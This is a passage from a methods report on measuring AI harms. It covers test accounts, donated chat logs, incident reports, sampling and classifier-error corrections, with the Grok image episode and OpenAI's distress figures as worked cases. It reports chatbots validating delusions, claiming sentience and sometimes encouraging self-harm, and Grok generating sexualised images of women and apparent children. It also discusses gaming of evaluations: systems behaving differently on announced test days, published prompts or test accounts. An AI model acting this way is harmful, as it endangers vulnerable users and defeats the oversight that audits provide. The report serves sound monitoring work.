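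Outsiders can also compare one product before and after a change. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which added protective features for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, had tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts in July and early August. After the launch it ran the same prompts on the same kinds of account, for more than 4,000 prompts in total. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but that others had got worse. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have.

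Parental alerts performed worst. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that testers talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour without triggering an alert. The institute used more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's. OpenAI replied that much of the testing was done before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026)). The institute's head, Tom Siegel, then said that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts (NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026)).

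The institute did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, and inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. But those accounts had probably also been linked for weeks, so OpenAI's explanation would also account for the pattern. Siegel's reply is evidence against OpenAI's explanation, but it is based on a small sample of several accounts. The testers could find out which explanation is right by linking new accounts, leaving them idle for two weeks and then starting the conversations.

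The institute's test of age detection has a related problem, because a new account run by an adult researcher may not look much like a teenager's. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. But OpenAI predicts age from several signals, including the account's age, when the person uses it and what they talk about, and says this can take up to two weeks. Volkswagen's software detected a test by its unusual driving pattern and responded in a way meant to deceive. A chatbot could also treat an unusual account differently without anyone intending to deceive.

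Test accounts are most like the road tests of Volkswagen's diesels, because researchers obtain the ordinary product and operate it themselves. The road tests had two advantages, since many people really do drive through San Diego and the law set a limit to compare the results with. Chatbots have few such limits, but a company's own promise can serve as one. For example, OpenAI had told parents that they would receive alerts in certain high-risk situations, so a tester could check whether an alert arrived without first deciding how much risk is acceptable.

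### Chat logs that users donate

Data donation gives researchers conversations that people actually had with chatbots. Researchers advertise for volunteers, who upload their chat histories. The researchers then remove names and other identifying details and label the messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* used logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. The users themselves or their families supplied the logs. Some participants answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and journalists referred a few.

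The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, too many to label by hand. The team drew up 28 codes, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts", and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash apply them. On a sample of 560 messages, Gemini's labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time. It performed much worse on some codes, and the team recommends the tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before people read the messages.

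Gemini flagged 15.5% of the users' messages for delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages for claiming or suggesting that the chatbot was sentient. Two researchers read all 81 messages that Gemini had flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages over a few months, which a two-hour session with a test account can't reproduce.

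These percentages describe 19 people, each of whom had to suffer harm, recognise it (or have a relative who did), hear about the study, still have the logs, and be willing to show strangers very private messages. People who still believe what the chatbot told them have little reason to volunteer as its victims. The team also excluded logs with no sign of delusion, so all 19 showed delusions by design. Applying the 15.5% to ChatGPT's users in general would be a mistake. Logs that emerge from lawsuits have a similar bias, since they come from people harmed badly enough to sue.

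Donated logs serve the same purpose as flow records did in the study of English sewage works. The sewage researchers could compare spills with days known to be normal, but the chatbot study had no logs from unharmed users. A comparison group would be needed to find out whether chatbots also claim to be sentient in many conversations that do no damage.

Recruiting ordinary users before anything goes wrong would help outsiders observe harm. Dai and colleagues describe a precedent from 2020 and 2021, when Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. The study found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos and that people who did not speak English fared worst. Volunteers who install such an extension are still not typical users, but they have not all come forward because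 something went badly wrong.

### Reports from users and incident databases

Many more people can report a harm than can donate a log. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news headlines from around the world. Both consist mostly of news events. In the OECD monitor's entry on Grok, AI wrote the summary and the reason for classing the event as an incident, and the entry carries a notice that the information should not be treated as the OECD's official view. An entry may also have little to do with how well a system works. Dai and colleagues cite an entry about New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software, where the harm was that the police used it at all.

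Other schemes collect reports directly from people. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed reports that the Human Line Project collected through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. They kept 185 after removing duplicates and reports with too little detail. Affected people submitted 95 of these, and relatives, partners, friends and others submitted 90. Raters with clinical experience found delusional beliefs in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Of all 185 reports, 57% mentioned social isolation, 33% a relationship breakdown and 17% a job loss. Four described a death by suicide. Nobody verified the accounts, and Morrin and colleagues present the results as an early warning rather than an estimate of prevalence or evidence of cause.

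The results depend heavily on who filled in the form, so a different mix of reporters would have produced different totals from the same harms. About 31% of first-hand reports mentioned isolation, compared with 84% of second-hand ones. Second-hand reports also mentioned loss of insight (not realising one is unwell) much more often. People in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it, or relatives may write in only about the worst cases. The Human Line Project also helped to recruit for the study of donated logs, so some of the same people may appear in both. This makes the two studies weaker confirmation of each other than they seem.

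The counts also don't measure rates of harm. Of the 185 reports, 126 concerned ChatGPT and seven concerned Claude. These numbers would show the chatbots' relative danger only if both had equal numbers of similar users who were equally likely to report. ChatGPT has far more users, and Morrin and colleagues suggest that its higher count may simply reflect its market share.

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System collects reports of illness after vaccination, and its analysts look for illnesses reported more often than a baseline would predict. Early in the rollout of Covid-19 vaccines, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the reports helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Officials could do this because they knew roughly how many doses people had received and how often myocarditis occurs anyway. Independent monitors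 don't know how much people use chatbots or how often the same harms occur without them.

Outsiders can use surveys to estimate how many people use AI, which is part of the missing denominator for a rate of harm. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed a representative sample of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in 2026 about their use of AI assistants and companions. Independent groups can run similar surveys. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports from its own survey that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds have used AI chatbots. These figures count people rather than conversations. They also don't show what share of harmed users report anything, so dividing the number of reports by the number of users gives a reporting rate, not a rate of harm.

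Dai and colleagues propose a more deliberate scheme called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by one system report their experiences, an administrator pools the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. For example, a hospital might collect doctors' notes on an AI scribe's mistakes and find that it tends to go wrong when patients must take medicines on a schedule. A developer that runs its own scheme can check reports against its logs and fix the fault, but it can also ignore the reports. An outside group can apply pressure through the press or the courts, but it knows little beyond what the reports contain. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

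Many researchers do not know where to send a report. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and the longest form had 53 fields. Their system, FLARE-AI, requires six answers and can send one report to several developers, databases and security agencies. They have not yet measured whether it increases reporting.

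Developers may not respond to the reports they receive. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful answers from a test account registered to an Irish teenager. According to its *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, it received one reply in two weeks, which did not identify the report it was answering.

In pollution monitoring, the nearest equivalent is the "sniffers" who lived near refineries. Their reports of smells could be used to decide where and when to take a sample, but the number of complaints did not measure the concentration of benzene.

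### Records kept by hospitals, schools, police and insurers

Public bodies and insurers record what happened to people whether or not anyone suspected that an AI system was involved. A monitor with permission to use these records can search them for mentions of AI, or compare the number of recorded events before and after a product changed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* cites a study by Olsen and colleagues, who searched a large collection of psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients who indicated that a chatbot may have played a harmful role in their mental health.

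The patients in these psychiatric notes had not volunteered for a study of chatbots, so the notes avoid the worst of the self-selection in donated logs. But a search of the notes finds only patients who mentioned a chatbot to a psychiatrist who then wrote it down. It will miss cases where the clinician never asks about chatbots. As clinicians become more aware of the subject, they are likely to mention chatbots in their notes more often, even if the harm doesn't increase.

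It is harder to show that a chatbot caused the harm. A person who is becoming psychotic may sleep badly, avoid friends and spend the night talking to a chatbot. The notes would then show heavy use followed by a crisis, just as they would if the chatbot had brought on the crisis. Many of the people affected were already ill. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 55% of the first-hand reporters mentioned an existing psychiatric diagnosis. A chatbot can make an existing illness worse, but showing that it did requires some idea of how the patient would have fared without it.

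Totals are unlikely to reveal a small effect. Suppose a city's hospitals admit about 1,000 people with psychosis in a typical year. Chance alone would make that number vary by about 60 in either direction, so 20 extra admissions caused by chatbots would not stand out. Someone who read the patients' notes might easily spot those cases.

Outsiders have a better opportunity when a product changes on a known date, because they can compare harm before and after. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over between chats. Morrin and colleagues found that most of the harms in their sample began between April and September of that year, but only 86 of the 185 reports gave a date, and chatbot use was growing anyway. Hospital admissions over the same months would be a fairer test because they do not depend on who chose to fill in a form. Even a clear rise in admissions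 would not show whether the update or the memory caused it.

Hospital records don't identify which AI system, if any, contributed to a patient's harm. A patient's own chat log can provide that information, so hospital records become much more informative when researchers can combine them with donated logs.

Harm is easier to trace to a self-driving car than to an image generator. A police report or an insurance claim normally identifies the vehicle, and the insurer knows how many vehicles it covers and for how long, so it can calculate a claim rate. Outsiders still need to establish whether the software was driving and at fault. By contrast, a school that deals with a faked nude picture of a pupil knows who was harmed, but may never learn which image generator produced it.

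| Route | Does it show that the harm exists? | Does it show how common the harm is? | Does it show what caused the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public outputs | Yes for harmful outputs, less often for their effects on people | Only for products whose outputs are public, and only with proper sampling | It can identify the product, but seldom what the output did to anyone |
| Test accounts | It shows that the product can give harmful answers | No; it gives a failure rate for the chosen prompts | It can show that an update or setting changed the answers |
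| Donated logs | Yes, in detail, for the people who donate | No, because donors select themselves | It shows the order of events, but needs unharmed users for comparison |
| User reports and incident databases | Yes, if someone verifies the reports | No, without the amount of use and the share of harms reported | Rarely; it suggests what to investigate |
| Outcome records | Yes for the outcome, but AI appears only if someone recorded it | Sometimes, if the records cover a whole population and identify the AI system | Rarely alone; better with chat logs or a dated change to the product |

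## How should AI harms be sampled?

A count of harmful outputs can be used to estimate their prevalence only if the examined cases are representative of the unexamined ones. Whether they are depends on the sampling frame, meaning the list or stream of cases a monitor draws from, and on when the monitor draws from it. American air monitoring has had trouble with both the frame and the timing.

### When and where air monitors run

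Between 2001 and 2013, about 42% of US monitors for particulate matter (tiny particles in the air) took readings only one day in six. Daily readings cost nearly twice as much. The EPA published the monitoring dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used daily satellite data to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 of these sites, in 563 counties.

Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's readings had been above the annual limit, and it was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, but Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to time pollution around the monitoring schedule. There was no gap around sites that took readings every day, or around more than 800 monitors that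 mostly followed the same six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no air quality standard. When a site closed, the gap around it disappeared.

An error of 1.6% would hardly mislead anyone about ordinary air quality. The 7% gap is more serious because it appears when a county is in danger of breaking the rules. The satellite data can't show who cut the pollution, but local governments probably played a part. They were about 10% more likely on monitored days to issue air quality warnings, which urge residents to drive less and save energy. Around sites that took readings one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, so sampling more often may remove most of the problem.

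Missing data can also bias estimates of harm. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether air pollution monitors tended to shut down on days when local governments were forecasting bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with this suspicious pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Anyone who assumed that the missing days were like the others would have underestimated the pollution there.

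Even an accurate monitor that runs every day measures only what it was built to measure, and only where it is installed. For *America’s air monitors are disappearing. So is your power to expose polluters* (Alexander, 2026), the news organisation Floodlight examined 100 of the largest industrial polluters in Kentucky, Louisiana, Ohio and West Virginia. For 71 of them, no government monitor in the state measured the chemical each released most. The number of government monitors nationwide has fallen by nearly half in 20 years, and a 2025 study that Alexander cites found that nearly six in ten US counties had no public monitor. A map of the official readings would show no problem in those places even if the air was polluted.

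### From 20,000 Grok images to three million

The best worked example for AI comes from January 2026. X had introduced a feature that let users edit any posted image with the chatbot Grok in one click. Many users asked Grok to undress the people in photos, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) used a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January.

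An image counted as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. An AI model applied this definition and judged 12,995 of the images to be sexualised. The estimate is then a matter of scaling up:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 65.0%

65.0% × 4.62 million = about 3.0 million

The Center rounds the total to 4.6 million, but its published estimate of 3,002,712 implies about 4.62 million. Dividing 3,002,712 by the 15,840 minutes in 11 days gives 190 images a minute, the figure used in many headlines.

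Another random sample of 20,000 would have given a slightly different answer. If *p* is the share found and *n* the size of the sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

This comes to 0.66 percentage points, or about 31,000 images when scaled to the total, so sampling error could move the estimate of three million by only about 1%.

The researchers also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. These make up 0.5% of the sample, which scales to about 23,000 images in total, with a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Although this estimate comes from the same 20,000 images, it could be off by about 20% in either direction, because precision for a rare category depends almost entirely on how many cases are found, and the sample contained only 101.

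### Errors in the classifier

Both ranges assume that every image was labelled correctly. The Center reports that its AI tool had an F1 score of 95% for sexualised images. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged images that are sexualised) and recall (the share of sexualised images that the tool flags). The Center gives only the combined score, so readers can't tell whether the mistakes were mostly false alarms or mostly misses.

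If the score holds for these 20,000 images, label errors could shift the estimate of three million by about 300,000 in either direction, ten times the sampling error. If every mistake was a false alarm, the sample contained about 11,760 sexualised images, which scale to 2.7 million. If every mistake was a miss, it contained about 14,360, which scale to 3.3 million. If the two kinds of mistake were equally common, they would cancel out and the estimate would not change.

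Epidemiologists have long had a correction for this, because medical tests have the same problem. It needs two error rates. Sensitivity is another name for recall. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags by mistake. As the derivation in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* shows, the flagged cases consist of true cases the classifier caught and harmless cases it flagged wrongly:

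observed share = sensitivity × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) studied security flaws in "skills", the add-ons that people install for AI agents. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of skills as vulnerable. On 200 skills with known answers, it had caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones (82.5%) and wrongly flagged 8 of the 137 others (5.8%). Correcting for these errors gives (0.261 − 0.058) ÷ (0.825 − 0.058), or 26.5%. The correction is small because the misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

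The classifier's errors would not balance if the flaw were rare. If only 1% of skills were vulnerable and the classifier had the same error rates, it would flag about 0.8% of all skills correctly and 5.7% wrongly, for an observed share of 6.6%, more than six times the true share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prove that an imperfect AI judge overstates how common something is when it is rare and understates it when it is common. The crossover point depends on the judge's two error rates.

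Images of children are one such rare category in the Grok sample. A classifier that wrongly flagged one image in 200 would produce about 100 false alarms in 20,000 images, so it could report 101 cases when only about one was real. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in daily measurements at the image-sharing site Pinterest. If 0.1% of what users see breaks a rule and the labelling model has a false positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the violations it finds are false.

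According to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days*, the Center dealt with this by having reviewers look at each image that an OpenAI model had flagged as likely to show a child and confirm that the person appeared clearly under 18. The Center relied on the model for the 12,995 sexualised images as a whole. The manual check makes the count of 101 far more believable than the model's count alone would have been, though reviewers can still misjudge the age of a teenager or of a person who does not exist.

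Checking the flagged images doesn't show how many images of children the model missed. If it caught 80% of all the images showing children, the estimate should be about 29,000 instead of 23,000. To estimate how many it missed, reviewers would have to look at many images that the model did not flag. Even if they checked 1,000 of these at random and found no missed cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about three in 1,000, which allows for as many as 60 missed images among the 19,900 unflagged ones. The Center was also taking steps to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material, so a larger manual search would have been difficult.

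The correction relies on estimated error rates, and Lee and colleagues derive a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. When a harm is rare, most of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. If people labelled 1,000 harmless examples and found five false alarms, the margin on the rate would be about 0.4 percentage points, nearly as large as the 0.5% share of child images the Center was trying to measure. With so few flagged images, checking them all by hand is usually better than correcting the total with a formula.

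The correction also works badly when the classifier is weak, because the formula divides by sensitivity minus the false positive rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the result becomes unstable as that difference approaches zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an AI judge caught only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with customer-transaction agents. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on its exact error rates. If it reports none, no correction can recover the true share, because there is no reported rate to scale up.

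### Why the New York Times found 1.8 million

The New York Times published a separate estimate on the same day as the Center. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that at least 1.8 million (41%) of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualized. The European non-profit AI Forensics had already collected 20,000 images from the start of the episode. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, reported that 53% of those showed people in minimal clothing.

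| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 29 December–8 January | 31 December–8 January; images examined are from 1–7 January | 25 December–1 January |
| Images examined | 20,000, chosen at random | 525,000 | 20,000, not exhaustive |
| What counted | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women | People in minimal attire |
| Labelling | AI model; flagged images of children checked by hand | Two AI models; a selection checked by hand | AI model; 100 images checked by hand |
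| Share | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | 1.8 million | None |

The difference in dates explains little of the 1.2 million gap between the Center's and the Times's estimates. The Center's two extra days added only about 200,000 images of any kind. If 65% of the Times's 4.4 million images were sexualised, its estimate would be about 2.9 million.

The definitions explain more of the difference, because the Times counted only women, while the Center also counted men and children. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people shown in minimal attire appeared to be women. If the same proportion held in the Center's sample, counting only women would reduce its figure from 2.9 million to about 2.3 million. This adjustment is rough because Bouchaud used images from an earlier week and a different definition.

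About half a million images remain unexplained, most likely because of the labelling method. The Times counted an image only if one model found a woman in it and another judged it sexual, so a mistake by either could exclude it. If each model caught 90% of the images it should have, the pair would catch about 81%. The Center's definition also covers anyone in a swimsuit, but a model that looks for sexual content in general might well miss an ordinary beach photo. Conger and colleagues call their estimate conservative.

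The Times examined 26 times as many images as the Center, which would make its sampling error very small if it had chosen them at random. The extra images did not bring the two estimates closer, because the teams differed in what they counted and how they recognised it. They could settle this by exchanging a few hundred images and labelling them by hand under both definitions.

Earlier counts differed even more. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* mentions a December analysis by Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, which estimated about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute. According to the German broadcaster DW, Reuters counted 102 requests for Grok to put people in bikinis during ten minutes at midday on a Friday, or about ten a minute, compared with the Center's 190. All three figures could be right, because Grok was posting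 far fewer images in December and Reuters counted one kind of request during one short period. Use of a product varies by the hour, so ten minutes is a poor basis for an estimate covering 11 days.

### What the Grok estimates leave out

The estimate also depends on the total by which the monitor multiplies the sample's rate. The Times got its total of 4.4 million from Tweet Binder, an analytics firm that collects posts on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says that many such services have reliable data because they use X's official API. Their data are probably good enough, but a total 10% too high would inflate the estimate by about 300,000 images, again ten times the sampling error. The Center's total is consistent with the Times's, but this is reassuring only if the two came from different sources.

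The sampling frame contained only images that Grok posted publicly on X. People could also generate images in Grok's app and on its website, where nobody else saw them. The Star reports that Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, said people had generated 5.5 billion images from text prompts in 30 days. If that is right, the public images were well under 1% of the total. The private images may not have been sexualised at the same rate, so the 65% figure can't be applied to all 5.5 billion. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the app and website could produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X. The worst source may have been one that the monitors could not measure, as with the Floodlight polluters.

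Posts also disappear. By 15 January, only 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible in posts on X. A researcher who began collecting that day would have missed the rest and might have concluded that the problem was small. When outputs are public, monitors should save them continuously, or at least start as soon as they hear of a problem.

The Center did not collect the prompts or the original photos, so it couldn't tell how many people had consented or how many of the original images were already sexualised. Its report states both limits. The OECD monitor's AI-written summary nonetheless describes all three million images as "non-consensual". Many surely were, since users were openly asking Grok to undress strangers, but the number can't be estimated from this sample. To estimate it, a researcher would have to sample requests together with the original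 posts and check whether the person who asked for the edit was the person in the picture.

### How many cases does a sample need?

A monitor can work out the necessary sample size in advance. If *p* is a rough guess at the prevalence and *h* is the margin of error that the monitor will accept, the formula for a rare harm at 95% confidence is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* ÷ *h*²

Suppose a harm affects one user in 1,000 and the monitor wants to be within 20% of the true value. Then *p* is 0.001 and *h* is 0.0002, so the monitor needs a random sample of about 96,000 users, of whom about 96 would have suffered the harm. The Center got similar precision from its 101 images of children because it found a similar number of cases. Getting within 10% takes four times as many users, or about 384,000.

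These are large numbers for an outsider. The study of delusional chatbot conversations had logs from 19 people, and eSafety's survey covered 1,950 children. If a harm affected one child in 1,000, a survey that size would find about two cases on average and would have a 14% chance of finding none. Finding none would put the prevalence below about one in 650 with 95% confidence. For most rare harms, outsiders without access to the company's records can set only an upper limit like this.

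A monitor with a complete list of cases can save effort by sampling more heavily where harm is likely. Dobi and colleagues do this at Pinterest. They give an image a higher chance of selection if many people saw it or if a safety model scored it as risky, but every image has some chance. They then weight each image by the inverse of its chance of selection to remove the bias this creates.

If a crude filter marks 10,000 of a million chatbot conversations as risky, a monitor can read 1,000 of those and 1,000 of the rest. Each harmful conversation found in the risky group then represents 10, and each one found in the other group represents 990. If the monitor finds 100 in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is 1,000 + 990, or about 2,000, and half of that comes from a single conversation. The method works very well when the filter misses almost no harmful conversations, but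 gets much less reliable as the filter misses more.

Outsiders can use the method on public outputs by scoring them with their own model. For private conversations, the company would have to draw the sample or give someone else access to the full list. User reports are a poor substitute for sampling. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and the number of user-reported violations that moderators confirmed.

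### Users, conversations or outputs

A harm rate of one in 1,000 means little until the monitor specifies whether it is a share of replies, conversations or users. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, each of whom has 100 conversations with ten replies in each. The chatbot gives 1,000 harmful replies, two in each of 500 conversations. That is 0.1% of replies and 0.5% of conversations, however those conversations are spread among users. The share of users affected could be 1%, if the same ten users had all 500 conversations, or 50%, if 500 different users had one each.

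The best unit to sample depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how often a filter fails can measure the share of outputs that are harmful. Conversations are a better unit for harms that build up over many messages, such as a chatbot's growing agreement with a delusion, because each reply may not look alarming on its own. A health service that wants to know how many people may need help should count users.

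The person in a faked image is often not the user who requested it. Bouchaud describes several users asking Grok, under a teenager's post, for degrading versions of the same photo. A count of images would include every version, but a count of victims would include the girl only once. Harm can also be counted by views. Pinterest gives an image that a million people saw far more weight than one that nobody opened, which suits a study of harm to viewers but is a poor measure of harm to the person pictured.

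The correction for classifier error works only if the error rates and the observed share refer to the same unit. The one-in-five figure in *Catching One in Five* refers to patterns of defect, but correcting the share of bad conversational turns requires the judge's hit rate for individual turns. The paper therefore treats its corrected range only as a guide to the order of magnitude.

The unit also affects how much information a sample contains. A person who donates a chat history provides hundreds of conversations that resemble one another. If a monitor takes *m* conversations from each user and the correlation between one user's conversations is *r*, then

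effective sample = number of conversations ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If a monitor samples 12 conversations from each of 8,000 users, and conversations from the same user have a correlation of 0.3, the 96,000 conversations give only about as much precision as 22,000 independent ones. The monitor would do better to recruit more users and take fewer conversations from each. A random sample of individual images, like the Center's, avoids this problem as long as the question is about images.

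### Sampling a product that changes

A good estimate can go out of date within days. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in its first sample to below 10% on 13–14 January, so an average for the whole month would describe neither period. AI Forensics took the drop as a sign that X had added safeguards. But X had also restricted the feature to paying users a few days earlier, and this change in who was making requests could explain some or all of the drop.

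A monitor can distinguish a change in the product from a change in its users by sending the same prompts every day while also sampling real outputs. If the share of harmful real outputs falls but the responses to the fixed prompts stay the same, the users have probably changed. If the fixed prompts also produce fewer harmful responses, the product has probably changed. Many small samples are more useful for this than one large one, and the monitor should record the date of each and, where the company discloses it, the model version.

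The AI model that labels the outputs may change too. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues keep checking the labelling model against human judgments. If prevalence suddenly rises, they label the same images again and send the ones that most affect the result to experts before accepting the rise as real. An outside monitor who relies on a commercial model should do the same, because an update to that model could be mistaken for a change in the product being studied.

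Companies should not know when a test is coming or which accounts belong to the testers. Volkswagen needed special software to recognise a test, but Zou's study shows that a published calendar can be enough. A company that expected a child-safety audit in the first week of March could tighten its filters for that week and relax them afterwards. It could also fix its system's responses to the exact prompts in the last published test but not to similar ones.

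Monitors can make this harder by choosing test dates at random, using accounts with an ordinary history, and keeping some prompts secret. They can also copy Zou's design and look for the effect directly, by comparing failure rates on announced and unannounced test days, or on published prompts and new ones of the same kind and difficulty. If a chatbot does well only on the announced days or the published prompts, those results are a poor guide to what ordinary users get.

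## What do developers' own figures show, and what do they leave out?

A developer can draw a random sample from all the conversations on its servers, which no outsider can do, so on some questions its figures are the best available. But the developer also chooses the definitions, the dates and which results to publish. Developers publish most of their chatbot figures voluntarily, whereas EU law requires the largest online platforms to assess their own risks, and US regulators require reports of crashes involving self-driving cars.

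### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The shares below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and the numbers of people are those shares multiplied by 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that total earlier in the month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

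| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The three groups add up to 2.96 million, but some users showed more than one sign, so the true total is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, and 2.96 million, if they don't overlap at all.

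The shares also cover a single week. If 1.2 million people discussed suicidal plans each week, the number who did so over a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were always the same people, to about 62 million, if they were different people every week. OpenAI could work out the yearly figure from its account records, but nobody can derive it from the weekly one.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the signs of each problem and good and bad replies. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. A detection system then flagged conversations in ordinary use. OpenAI says in a footnote that it had to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. It also warns that because the signs are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the results considerably.

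Adjusting for detection errors with the Rogan-Gladen correction could change the estimate considerably. If the system detects 80% of users with suicidal plans and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, an observed share of 0.15% would mean a true share of about 0.06%, or 500,000 people. If it detects only half of them but wrongly flags just one in 10,000 of the others, the true share would be 0.28%, or 2.2 million people. OpenAI gave neither error rate and did not say whether it had already corrected the shares. "More than a million people a week" is a reasonable reading of the estimate, but the true number could plausibly be half or double that.

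These figures also do not measure harm done by ChatGPT. People had suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed, and any service with 800 million weekly users will reach many people who have them. Measuring harm would also require knowing how often ChatGPT answered these users badly and how they would have fared without it.

OpenAI estimated that its latest update had reduced the rate of replies falling short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and severe mental illness, and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. It did not give the rate before or after. If one in ten of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning had been getting a substandard reply each week, a 65% cut would leave 42,000 people still getting one, compared with 4,200 if it had been one in 100.

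### Test scores that look like failure rates

OpenAI also reported that the new model met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. The test covers more than whether a reply directs people to crisis helplines, and OpenAI chose the conversations because they were hard. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on these tests are "not representative of average production traffic." ABC7 News was therefore wrong to treat the remaining 9% as how often ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis helplines.

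OpenAI's choice of test cases may also exaggerate the new model's improvement. It built the new tests for mental illness and emotional reliance around conversations that its existing models handled poorly. Almost any other model would score higher than the existing ones on such cases, even if it were no better overall. On the mental illness test, the score rose from 27% to 92%. That gain is probably too large to come from selection alone, but a fresh random sample of real conversations would measure the improvement more fairly.

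As a check on the automated scoring, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time, so a classifier that matched one clinician perfectly would still disagree with another about a quarter of the time. The clinicians came from a network OpenAI had assembled, and they rated hard cases. Their ratings are decent evidence that the new model handles such cases better, but they can't confirm the 0.15% figure.

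### Later updates and calls for checking

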